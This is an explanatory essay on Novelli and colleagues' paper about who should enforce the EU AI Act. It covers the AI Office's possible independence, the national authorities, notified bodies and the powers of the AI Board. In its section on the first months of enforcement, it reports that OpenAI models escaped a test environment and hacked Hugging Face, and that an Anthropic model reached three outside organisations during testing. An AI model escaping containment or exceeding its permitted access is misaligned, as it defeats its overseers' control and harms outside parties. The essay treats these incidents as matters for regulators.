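# Novelli, Hacker, Morley, Trondal and Floridi on who should enforce the EU AI Act

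## The AI Act's enforcement bodies and the question the authors ask

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and divides enforcement between the European Commission and authorities in the 27 member states. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) explain that division and propose five changes to it. Claudio Novelli works in legal studies at the University of Bologna, Philipp Hacker in digital law at European University Viadrina, and Jessica Morley at Yale's Digital Ethics Center. Jarle Trondal is a political scientist at the universities of Agder and Oslo who studies EU administration. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, holds posts at Bologna and Yale.

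The authors posted a preprint in May 2024, and the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published the article online that September. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo funded Novelli's contribution through the University of Bologna, and the authors declare no competing interests. Banks are among the companies the Act regulates, and the article suggests that the German banking regulator could house an AI unit, but none of the five proposals depends on banking.

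The preprint appeared shortly before the law was final. According to European Sources Online, the Council, where member states' governments vote on EU laws, formally approved the Act on 21 May 2024, and it was published in the Official Journal on 12 July. The journal version still contains traces of older drafts. For instance, it cites Article 73 for the Commission's power to adopt certain detailed rules, but in the adopted Act that power is in Article 97, and Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents. Anyone using the paper as a guide to the law should check its article numbers.

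### Who enforces what

The most important distinction for enforcement is between AI systems and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. An AI system is a working application, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A GPAI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is a component on which a company can build many different applications.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, lists four levels: unacceptable, high, transparency and minimal. The Act bans systems in the unacceptable group. Providers of high-risk systems must show that their products meet set requirements before selling them, and authorities check the products again once they are on the market. The rules for the transparency group mostly require telling people that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content. GPAI models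 have their own rules, with extra safety duties for those that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

National authorities enforce the rules for most systems, but the Commission alone enforces those for GPAI models. Under Article 101, it can fine providers of these models 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, as *First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) notes.

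The Commission also supervises some AI systems. Under the original Act, its AI Office supervised a system if the same provider had built both the system and the GPAI model it was based on. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also added AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. So a company that turns its own model into a chatbot answers to the Commission for both, while a different company that builds a recruitment tool on that model answers to a national authority for the tool.

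Each country usually has several national authorities enforcing the Act. Under Article 74 of the amended Act (set out in full in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), financial supervisors check high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services. Data protection authorities, or bodies that meet similar conditions, check AI in policing, migration and justice. Existing product regulators check AI in the products they already oversee. One market surveillance authority in each country also serves as the single point of contact. Member states had to name their single points of contact by August 2025, but in March 2026 Marcelin found that the Commission's list included them for eight of the 27 states. The heaviest part of the national authorities' work is still to come, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the main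 high-risk rules. The rules for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

Novelli and colleagues count seven bodies below the Commission. The list below follows their table in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Robust governance for the AI Act* (2024) and gives the legal position after the 2026 amendments.

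| Body | Who appoints it | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The Commission, which runs it inside its digital policy department, DG CNECT | Yes, acting in law as the Commission: over GPAI providers and over the systems described above |
| AI Board | Each member state names one representative | No. It advises and coordinates |
| Advisory Forum (industry, civil society, academia) | The Commission | No. It gives opinions on request |
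| Scientific Panel (independent experts) | The Commission | No, but it can alert the AI Office to systemic risks |
| Notifying authorities | Each member state | Yes. They approve notified bodies and can suspend or withdraw approval |
| Notified bodies | The notifying authority approves organisations that apply | Only the provider under assessment: they grant or refuse its certificate |
| Market surveillance authorities | Each member state | Yes. They can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines |

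In the article's text, Novelli and colleagues write that the Commission and the Board choose the Advisory Forum's members. Their table lists only the Commission, as does *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

In 2024 Novelli and colleagues described the AI Office as a body that supports the Commission's decisions and issues no binding ones of its own. That was fair, but the Office and the Commission are less distinct than this suggests. Article 3(47) of the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats every mention of the Office as a mention of the Commission, so the Office is not a separate legal person that could bind anyone. The 2026 amendments refer to the AI Office opening investigations, inspecting premises and imposing fines, and under the same definition these are the Commission's acts. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on how regulators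 learn under the Act, uses the term "quasi-agency" for this combination of operational importance and legal dependence.

### Who writes the detailed rules, and who can stop them

Much of the Act needs further measures to supply the detail. CMS expected more than 80, counting guidelines and two kinds of binding Commission rule, delegated acts and implementing acts. The institutions that can block a delegated act differ from those that can block an implementing act.

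A delegated act supplements the law or changes its non-essential parts. The Commission can adopt one to add a use of AI to the high-risk list, or to adjust the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a GPAI model poses systemic risk. That threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) used to train the model. Novelli and colleagues consider this power very important because they think the threshold is going out of date as smaller models become more capable.

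Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states, who have no vote. The European Parliament and the Council can then each veto the act by objecting within three months under Article 97 (the paper gives two), and either can extend that period by three more. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. That power lasts five years and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

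An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law without changing it. The Commission uses implementing acts, for example, to establish the Scientific Panel and to set common rules for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI under an authority's supervision. A committee of member state representatives checks the Commission's use of these acts, under a system that EU lawyers call comitology.

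Novelli and colleagues write that under the AI Act this stage involves only the AI Board, but the adopted text contradicts this. Article 98, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XI*, has a committee assist the Commission, as defined in Regulation 182/2011, the EU's general law on comitology. That committee is separate from the Board, and Article 50(7), on codes of practice for labelling AI-generated content, gives the two bodies different roles. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it judges whether a code is adequate. If it finds the code inadequate and wants to impose common rules instead, it must go through the committee. Both bodies draw on the same 27 governments, which may be why the authors conflated them.

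The difference matters because the committee can block the Commission's drafts. Under Article 5 of Regulation 182/2011, it votes by qualified majority. The Commission cannot adopt a draft the committee votes against, though it may amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee of the same states. If there is no majority either way, the Commission can usually proceed. The European Parliament has no veto here. So member states acting together have more control over the Act's detailed rules than the article suggests. But they cannot overturn one another's decisions in individual cases through either the committee or the Board. The authors' proposal on the Board is meant to close that gap, so it still holds despite the mistake.

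The committee has since lost some of its power. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could approve a GPAI code of practice, which explains how model providers can meet their duties, by implementing act, and governments could block the approval by a vote in the committee. The European Union removed the power to approve codes this way in the Digital Omnibus, on the ground that they have limited legal effect. The Commission now publishes its own assessment of a code after considering the opinion of the Board, through which governments can advise the Commission but not block it.

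### Robustness as the standard of judgement

The authors ask how to arrange these bodies so that the Act applies uniformly across the EU and keeps working as the technology changes. They judge arrangements by their robustness, which they define as the capacity of institutions to uphold their core functions, purposes and values, and keep their critical structures, by adapting and innovating when disrupted. The idea comes from *Robust Governance in Turbulent Times* (2024), a short book by Christopher Ansell, Eva Sørensen, Jacob Torfing and the article's co-author Jarle Trondal.

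Under this definition, an institution that never changes can fail the test. For example, the systemic-risk threshold is meant to catch the models capable of the most harm, and a figure fixed in 2024 would do that less well each year. The Commission can keep the threshold serving its purpose by changing the figure through a delegated act.

Robustness is a loose standard for choosing between institutional designs, though. Novelli and colleagues do not say how to measure it or how much is enough, and they apply the word generously. For instance, they find that the framework for notified bodies "looks robust", and then list serious gaps in its safeguards against conflicts of interest. The standard can also support opposite advice. They suggest that the Commission maintain units that duplicate the work of an independent AI Office as a check on it, but they invoke Ockham's razor to recommend merging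 the expert bodies to remove duplication. Either recommendation may be sensible, but they need further argument about each body to show why duplication is a useful safeguard in one case and wasteful in the other.

The authors base their argument on the Act, the Commission decision that created the AI Office, existing research on public administration, and experience from other fields such as data protection and medicines. They collected no new data through interviews with officials, staff counts or comparisons of enforcement records, and in mid-2024 there was almost no enforcement to study. They are partly responding to a gap in research. EU law increasingly shapes how member states organise their own administrations, which governments regard as their own business, but scholars know little about how it does so. The Act is an example, since it requires national authorities to have permanent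 staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

The paper's claims about what each body may do can be checked against the law, and they mostly hold up, apart from slips like the one about the committee. Its claims about what would happen under a different design deserve less trust because they are predictions by analogy. For example, the authors base their prediction that an independent AI Office would stay close to the Commission on earlier findings about other EU agencies, some of them from Trondal's work with M. Egeberg. Those findings make the prediction plausible, but it is an open question whether an agency that supervises a handful of very rich AI companies would behave like one that assesses food additives.

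The article's five proposals are these:

1. The AI Office should become a decentralised agency with its own legal identity, like the European Food Safety Authority or the European Medicines Agency.
2. The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel should merge into a single advisory body.
3. The EU should strengthen its existing network of agencies or create an AI Coordination Hub, in which regulators with overlapping responsibilities would take decisions together.
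4. The AI Board should have a means of correcting national decisions that depart from the Act, above all on biometric surveillance.
5. A dedicated unit, perhaps inside the AI Office, should identify the best and worst practices across all the enforcement bodies, and the Office and the Board should face reviews before and after they act.

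## Should the AI Office be independent of the Commission?

Novelli and colleagues set out three ways to organise AI enforcement at EU level. The EU could keep the work inside the Commission, in a new or existing department, or give it to an agency at arm's length from the Commission. It could also use a hybrid, in which a Commission department is responsible for AI and works closely with one or more agencies. They consider the hybrid the most robust because it balances the strengths and weaknesses of the other two. The EU has mostly followed the first design, since the AI Office sits inside DG CNECT.

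### What the authors find wrong with the present Office

Most of Novelli and colleagues' complaints concern control and resources. The Office has no legal identity of its own and depends on DG CNECT's management plan for its priorities and its share of the budget. The Act guarantees national authorities staff and money, but Novelli and colleagues found no similar guarantee for the Office. They suspect that lawmakers expected it to borrow people from DG CNECT. They also found no procedure for settling disagreements with other EU bodies. For example, the Office might stress the benefits of a new healthcare system while the European Data Protection Board insists on strict limits to its use of patient data.

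They also worry about secrecy. The Office follows the Commission's rules on public access to documents, which allow officials to withhold anything that would harm a company's commercial interests. The authors think this exception is too broad and want it read more narrowly for the AI Office. That seems right, since the documents outsiders most need, such as a provider's safety tests, are the ones the provider is most likely to call commercially sensitive. But moving the Office out of the Commission would not solve this. Frontex, the EU border agency they cite as an example of poor transparency, already has the separate legal status they recommend.

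### The agency proposal and its risks

Under the proposal, the AI Office would become a decentralised agency with a defined mission, executive powers and some freedom from the Commission's political agenda. It could issue binding decisions, which companies could appeal and challenge in court. Novelli and colleagues also consider turning the Office into a service shared by the EU institutions, like the cybersecurity team CERT-EU, but such services mainly support other bodies and do not regulate anyone.

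Novelli et al. take the European Food Safety Authority and the European Medicines Agency as their models, but neither is a good template for an agency that fines AI companies. The first gives scientific advice. The second recommends which medicines to authorise, but the Commission decides. Two financial agencies are much closer to what Novelli et al. want, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel explains in *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026). The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) can both investigate companies directly and fine them.

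Novelli and colleagues concede that an agency could go wrong in several ways. It could act against the Commission's wishes, a problem they call agency drift. It could become isolated from the other EU institutions, and might use its separate status to cut its workload, for instance by declaring that it covers only "pure AI" and not AI built into other products. It could also lack democratic legitimacy, because it would hold considerable power at a distance from elected politicians.

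Novelli et al. respond to the concern about drift by arguing that EU agencies tend to stay close to the Commission department in their field. They also suggest that the Commission keep units that duplicate some of the agency's work, so that it has the expertise to oversee the agency. They propose to address the legitimacy problem by having the agency reviewed, perhaps by the Commission, before and after it acts, with the duplicate units as a further safeguard.

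The arguments about drift rest on two articles that Trondal wrote with Morten Egeberg. "Researching European Union Agencies" (2017) reviews existing research, and Novelli and colleagues cite it for the finding that an agency's main contacts are in its "parent" department. "Political Leadership and Bureaucratic Autonomy" (2009) used questionnaires that Norwegian civil servants answered at three points over two decades. Agency officials were less attentive to signals from politicians than ministry officials were, even after Egeberg and Trondal allowed for rank, type of task and the issue's political sensitivity. Agency officials were more attentive to politicians where the ministry had more staff in the same field.

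The 2009 study supports the idea of a duplicate unit, at least for Norwegian ministries. But it also exposes a problem, because the unit would prevent drift by making the agency more responsive to political leaders, whose influence the agency is supposed to escape. The authors don't say how much of this influence they would accept.

### Is the agency the hybrid under another name?

The article is inconsistent about which design it recommends. It first ranks the hybrid highest. Later it describes an agency as a "potentially more effective" alternative to clarifying the present Office's rules, and the conclusion lists the agency first among its five proposals.

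One can reconcile these passages, because an agency with a Commission unit shadowing it would look a lot like the hybrid. But the authors never make this connection, and they treat the shadow unit as optional. If the Commission relied on periodic reviews instead, it would have the plain agency that they ranked below the hybrid.

The label also doesn't specify who makes the decisions. In one hybrid, the agency would test models and the Commission would decide whether to fine anyone, which would leave political control roughly as it is. In another, the agency would impose the fines and the Commission would only observe. The paper's arguments for independence support the second version.

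### A case from first request to fine

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a provider's safety tests missed its model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The provider has an annual turnover of €10 billion, and the Commission has already classified the model as posing systemic risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers the Office could use, one after another.

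Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand the provider's test results and technical documents. If these are not enough, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can then order the provider to reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it demands access or measures. If the provider offers suitable commitments on a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

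The Commission can also impose a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This provider could pay up to €300 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to supply information or refusing access to a model, but the Act has no such tier. The European Commission's *Article 101* page applies the higher ceiling to failures to supply information, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists refusing access under it too. Withholding evidence of a breach therefore doesn't lower the maximum fine a provider faces.

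Novelli and colleagues do not specify which of these decisions their agency would take. Zenner and Koomen (2026) do so in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, a more detailed plan for a Digital Enforcement Agency covering AI, data and online platforms. Kai Zenner heads the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen is an independent technology and democracy analyst. The table compares their plan with current law.

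| Step | Who decides now | Who would decide under Zenner and Koomen's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the model as a systemic risk | The Commission | The Commission |
| Demanding information (Article 91) | The Commission, through the AI Office | The agency |
| Evaluating the model (Article 92) | The Commission, through the AI Office | The agency |
| Ordering measures (Article 93) | The Commission | The agency |
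| Imposing a fine (Article 101) | The Commission | The agency's executive board, where the Commission has a seat but no vote |
| Hearing an appeal | The EU courts | An internal board of appeal, then the EU courts |

The AI Office's specialists would probably do much the same work if the Office became an independent agency, because most of the agency's staff would come from the Commission. Independence would make a difference when they recommended withdrawing a popular American model or fining its owner. Those recommendations now go to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States.

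### The case for leaving the Office where it is

In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with legal personality, although the Office would mainly have coordinated national authorities and could not have fined model providers. The final law dropped the idea of an independent body. Cost is a common objection to such bodies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, reports that member states have been unwilling to pay for a new digital enforcer, and that both Brussels and national governments have been reluctant to give up their powers.

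An agency would also take time to set up. According to Bruegel, AMLA will be fully operational about four years after its creation in June 2024. An AI agency created when the Act entered into force and set up at the same pace would not be ready until mid-2028. The Commission already had a department, staff and legal procedures when it received the power to fine GPAI providers in August 2026.

Another consideration is the Meroni doctrine, which Novelli and colleagues do not mention by name. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission's predecessor could not give outside bodies broad discretion over policy. The Court relaxed this rule in 2014, in a case about ESMA's power to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). It allowed an agency some discretion as long as the law set objective criteria and courts could review the agency's decisions. AMLA's creation suggests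 that EU lawmakers now think the doctrine allows agencies quite extensive powers.

Bruegel thinks an AI agency would run a fairly low legal risk because the Act is mainly a product law, and checking compliance leaves little room for discretion. This is convincing for questions such as whether a provider has kept its documents up to date, but less so for the cyberattack case. There, the agency would have to decide whether the provider had done enough about a danger that experts still struggle to measure, and whether to take the model off the market. Bruegel itself says that judging measures against systemic risk "may involve some subjectivity". An agency could probably get these powers, but the EU would have to write much tighter criteria for using them than the Act now contains.

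The most serious objection is that it may be too early to make the AI Office independent. In *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), the think tank Bruegel argued that the Commission could not be both a political body and a credible watchdog. In its fuller 2026 analysis, however, Bruegel recommended an agency only for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and illegal content, because it judged the rules on AI too unsettled. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no provisions on GPAI models, and lawmakers added them in a hurry after the release of ChatGPT. Bruegel argues that when rules are this unsettled, the officials who write them need colleagues with experience of enforcing them.

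That is a good reason to wait, but it applies less to GPAI models than to the rest of the Act. The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but did not change the August 2026 start date for GPAI enforcement, as Christoph noted during the negotiations. Zenner and Koomen add that the GPAI rules will have been in force for about two years by the time their agency could start.

### The first months of enforcement

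The Office had few staff when its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030, though the two figures may not cover quite the same jobs.

An agency would not automatically close that gap. Zenner and Koomen want their agency to have 450 to 500 staff for all its work, and expect about 350 to come from the Commission's existing enforcement teams, including posts the Commission plans to create as well as those it has filled. They would also charge supervised companies a fee, which could pay for more staff. But the Commission already charges large platforms a fee under the Digital Services Act, so the EU could introduce one for GPAI providers without creating an agency.

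Despite its size, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August, only three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

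The AI Office's first difficult case concerns two incidents from the summer. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Office had begun enforcing the rules and was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

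In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing, a doubt that an agency would also face. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

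The evidence of political interference comes from the enforcement of other digital laws; nothing in this record suggests it. Zenner and Koomen write that in 2025 the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital platforms, after the United States threatened tariffs. They also say that in early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally ordered the delay of a Google fine that the competition department had already prepared. Bertuzzi mentions media reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had lobbied to postpone a sanction against Google. But the Commission did eventually fine Apple and Meta, and Bertuzzi's outlet, Euronews, has reported an €890 million fine on Google despite looming US tariffs.

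These cases make pressure on the AI Office plausible, especially now that its first targets may be two leading American companies, but they are weak evidence of how often pressure changes a decision. As Bruegel points out, a regulator can distort enforcement by doing nothing, and outsiders rarely know enough to prove that it should have acted. If the investigations slip to January, nobody outside the Commission will know whether officials needed more time or politicians wanted a delay.

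### Would independence remove the pressure?

Bruegel makes its case for independence with a simple game. The EU gains B from enforcing its rules against an American company, and the United States loses L. If the United States responds with tariffs, the resulting trade war makes the EU lose D, which is larger than B, and the United States lose a further E. If the United States convinces the EU that it will always retaliate, the EU backs down, because enforcing would leave it with B − D, a loss, and backing down leaves it with zero. If an independent agency makes the decision, the Commission cannot back down. The United States then loses L without tariffs and L + E with them, so it has no reason to retaliate.

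The conclusion holds only if a foreign government has nobody else to threaten. Under Zenner and Koomen's plan, the Commission would still decide which models count as systemic risks, so a foreign government could press it to leave a model off the list. That government could also demand a change to the law or to the agency's budget. Bruegel's own example shows that threats may continue even when the regulator is independent. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened the United Kingdom over Ofcom's investigation of X, although the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations or fines.

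Research on existing regulators offers some support for independence. Bruegel cites a study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, which found that authorities with more formal independence had better reputations for the quality of their work, as did larger authorities. In other studies, the benefit disappeared when governments granted independence on paper but kept some control in practice. Bruegel calls the evidence limited but concludes that delegation would "greatly improve" EU digital enforcement. The evidence better supports a modest improvement, and more staff might achieve some of that without any change in legal status.

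### Zenner and Koomen's route to an agency

Zenner and Koomen try to avoid the cost and the political resistance by proposing reform in stages. In 2027, the EU would set up a forum for digital regulators to coordinate their work. During the 2028–2034 budget period, it would turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which runs EU funding programmes, into the Digital Enforcement Agency. They explain in a shorter version of the argument, *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026), that they chose this agency because nobody has much interest in defending it in its current form. In the long term, the EU would change its treaties to allow fully independent enforcers.

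Their design settles several questions that Novelli and colleagues leave open. The Commission would draw up a shortlist for the agency's chair, Parliament would approve a candidate and the Council would appoint them. Senior Commission officials and serving politicians could not apply. The law would set a deadline for each stage of a case, to avoid the years of delay common in data protection.

They understate the difficulty, though. In their summary, they promise "no new EU agency, no standalone legislative proposal", but their detailed plan requires a founding law, because an executive agency cannot enforce rules against private companies. It also requires amendments to each digital law that the new agency would enforce. The EU would save on offices and administrative systems but would still have to win the political argument about taking powers from the Commission.

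Bertuzzi's report on the plan includes no reply from the Commission. According to Zenner and Koomen, Commission insiders usually defend the present arrangement by citing the benefits of having the same institution implement and enforce the rules. Zenner and Koomen respond that the AI Office and the teams enforcing the platform laws have struggled to coordinate even on shared problems such as deepfakes.

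Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency, which would take over powers from the Commission itself.

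## How much power should national authorities keep?

National authorities enforce the Act's rules for most AI systems. Novelli and colleagues discuss how each country should organise this work and what should happen when a national authority does it badly.

### Three designs for a national authority

A government could create a new agency for AI alone. The agency would attract specialists, but it would know less about individual industries and take a long time to set up. The government could instead give the work to an existing regulator, which has staff and knows its sector. Banking supervisors, for example, have years of experience testing machine-learning models. But regulators might compete for the role, and the one chosen might neglect AI outside its field. Novelli and his colleagues prefer a competence centre inside an existing regulator, where lawyers and computer scientists would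 work together permanently or on particular cases.

Novelli and colleagues use Germany as their example, and rate a new agency as the weakest choice there. They also see a gap in each existing authority. The cybersecurity office, BSI, could identify technical risks but might not cover every regulatory question. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, has a broad remit but might lack AI expertise. The state data protection authorities know more about privacy than about AI's other effects. A competence centre could fill such gaps by bringing in outside experts, and they suggest attaching it to the Federal Network Agency or to BaFin, the banking regulator. They admit that technical staff would be hard to recruit, and that politicians might find it easier to give the work to an existing regulator.

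Germany's government has more or less followed this advice. In February 2026, the cabinet adopted a bill that gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency and sets up a coordination and competence centre there. But the bill had not passed parliament by June, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how states are applying the Act.

Spain created a new agency in 2023, before the Act was final, and so avoided the delay that Novelli et al. feared. Other Spanish regulators also supervise AI in their own sectors. Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies, and in September 2025 its government said Ireland was one of the few EU countries fully ready to enforce the rules (Euronews, 2025). A new National AI Office was due to take over coordination from a minister by August 2026.

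The choice of design doesn't seem to explain which countries were late. Cyprus gave every role to one commissioner and Finland divided the work among many regulators, but both had finished by June 2026. Spain had an agency three years earlier but still needed a law to name its notifying authority.

### How many states are ready?

The deadline for naming authorities was August 2025, but by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, according to the Future of Life Institute. Another 12 had named one of them or published plans, and six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Marcelin's March count of eight covers contact points, which are a different measure. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also has eight entries, but three are provisional, and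 it omits Denmark, whose law naming the authorities took effect in August 2025.

The Commission can take a state to court for failing to name an authority, but this can be slow. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) lists new cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to name or notify all the authorities required by the EU's deforestation law, which they had to do by December 2023. The EU has repeatedly postponed that law's main duties, which may partly explain the delay, but a similar delay under the AI Act would last until mid-2028.

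Ireland supported a German suggestion to extend the deadline for settling national supervision, according to the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects governments' views on the draft Digital Omnibus. The alternative was a standstill period before the Commission could start infringement proceedings. The final law included neither measure.

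### Unequal resources and the right to complain

Member states must report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and expert staff, but Novelli and colleagues still expect large differences between countries. They worry that slow investigations by poorly funded authorities would delay start-ups trying to enter the market. They also want to strengthen the EU Product Compliance Network, through which national authorities share test results and priorities.

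The concern about start-ups is probably misplaced, because market surveillance authorities mostly examine products already on sale. A slow authority is more likely to leave a harmful product on the market. Companies that obey the rules would then lose business to competitors that don't.

Complaints can help a small authority find problems. Novelli et al. thought it was unclear whether people harmed by an AI system could complain to a market surveillance authority. But under Article 85 of the adopted Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, even if the system hasn't harmed them.

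The paper's comparison with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, still shows a weakness in the AI Act's rules on complaints. Under the GDPR, an authority must tell complainants what it has done, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months. Article 85 of the AI Act only requires authorities to take complaints into account and handle them under their own procedures.

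### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Novelli et al. doubt that notified bodies are impartial, because these bodies earn fees from the companies whose high-risk systems they certify. They also often outsource work, which makes it harder for outsiders to see who did the assessment. If standards differ between countries, a company could look for a lenient assessor, which Novelli et al. call "conformity shopping".

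The Act deals with some of this. A provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse, and they remain responsible for work they subcontract. But a provider can still choose the most lenient body from the start, and it pays that body for the assessment.

Among the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, the problem can arise only for biometric systems, because only they may need a notified body. Providers of other listed systems, such as recruitment tools, assess their own products, so their conflict of interest is even more direct. For these systems, market surveillance authorities' checks after sale matter more than the rules on notified bodies.

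The Digital Omnibus did not fix the payment problem. It made the Commission responsible for certifying high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment. But the Commission must delegate the assessments to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly.

### What the AI Board lacks

Novelli and colleagues' main argument concerns disagreements between national authorities. The AI Board can advise these authorities but cannot overturn their decisions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, can issue binding decisions in some of their disputes under Article 65 of the GDPR. Novelli and colleagues fear that unless the AI Board has a similar power, some states will interpret the AI Act eccentrically, as they think Ireland's regulator did with the GDPR.

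Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases against it. For many American technology companies, that country is Ireland. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If it doesn't accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board decides.

Novelli and his co-authors cite the case about Facebook's transfers of European users' data to the United States. In July 2022 the Irish regulator proposed to stop the transfers without fining Facebook's owner, Meta. Four other authorities objected, and in April 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) ordered a fine, with a starting point of 20% to 100% of the legal maximum. That maximum is 4% of annual turnover, or roughly $4.7 billion on Meta's 2022 turnover of about $117 billion. The Irish regulator then fined Meta €1.2 billion. In an earlier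 case, it had proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and after the EDPB intervened it fined the company €225 million.

The EDPB's power clearly changed the penalties in these cases, so Novelli et al. are right that leaving this power out of the AI Act could matter. But they overlook Article 81, which gives the Commission a similar power over some national decisions.

### A comparable dispute under the AI Act

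Suppose an Irish company sells a recruitment program across the EU, built on another company's model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the French authority finds that the program ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The case would go through these steps, under Articles 79 and 81:

1. The French authority orders the company to correct the program or withdraw it, within 15 working days at most.
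2. If the company doesn't comply, France restricts the program on its own market and notifies the Commission and the other states.
3. The other states and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the restriction counts as justified and every state must take suitable measures of its own.
4. If Ireland objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. If it supports France, Ireland must also restrict the program. If it supports Ireland, France must lift its restriction.

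For practices that the Act bans, the time limits are shorter: 30 days to object and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

The Article 81 procedure solves much of the problem that Novelli et al. draw from the GDPR. Because there is no lead authority, a passive Irish regulator could not stop France from acting, and France's decision could end up binding Ireland. But the procedure covers only restrictions on a product, so the Commission could not use it to increase a fine the way the EDPB increased Meta's. At least one state must also have the staff and the will to start a case.

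### When a state does nothing

Article 81 has a bigger gap where a system operates in only one country. If that country's authority takes no action, the Commission has no national measure to review, and other states have no product on their markets to restrict. Police surveillance is such a case, and it is also the use where Novelli and colleagues most fear abuse. They warn that governments in countries where democracy is weakening could use biometric surveillance to suppress protest.

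In March 2025, for example, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who took part. The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Identifying people at a banned march is not one of these purposes. But identifying people later from recordings falls under the Act's high-risk rules, not the ban, so the legality of the Hungarian measure depends partly on how quickly the police make a match. After the Budapest march in June 2025, the police said they would not pursue the participants, so the case is better evidence of what a government may authorise than of mass identification.

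If the police did use the technology live, the Hungarian authorities would have to stop them. Hungary has since made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute. For policing, the Act requires a data protection authority or a similarly independent body, which a minister is not. Each member state also decides whether its public bodies can be fined. If the Hungarian authorities did nothing, the Commission could bring an infringement case against Hungary, but that could take years. Anyone the police identified this way could go to a Hungarian court, which could refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

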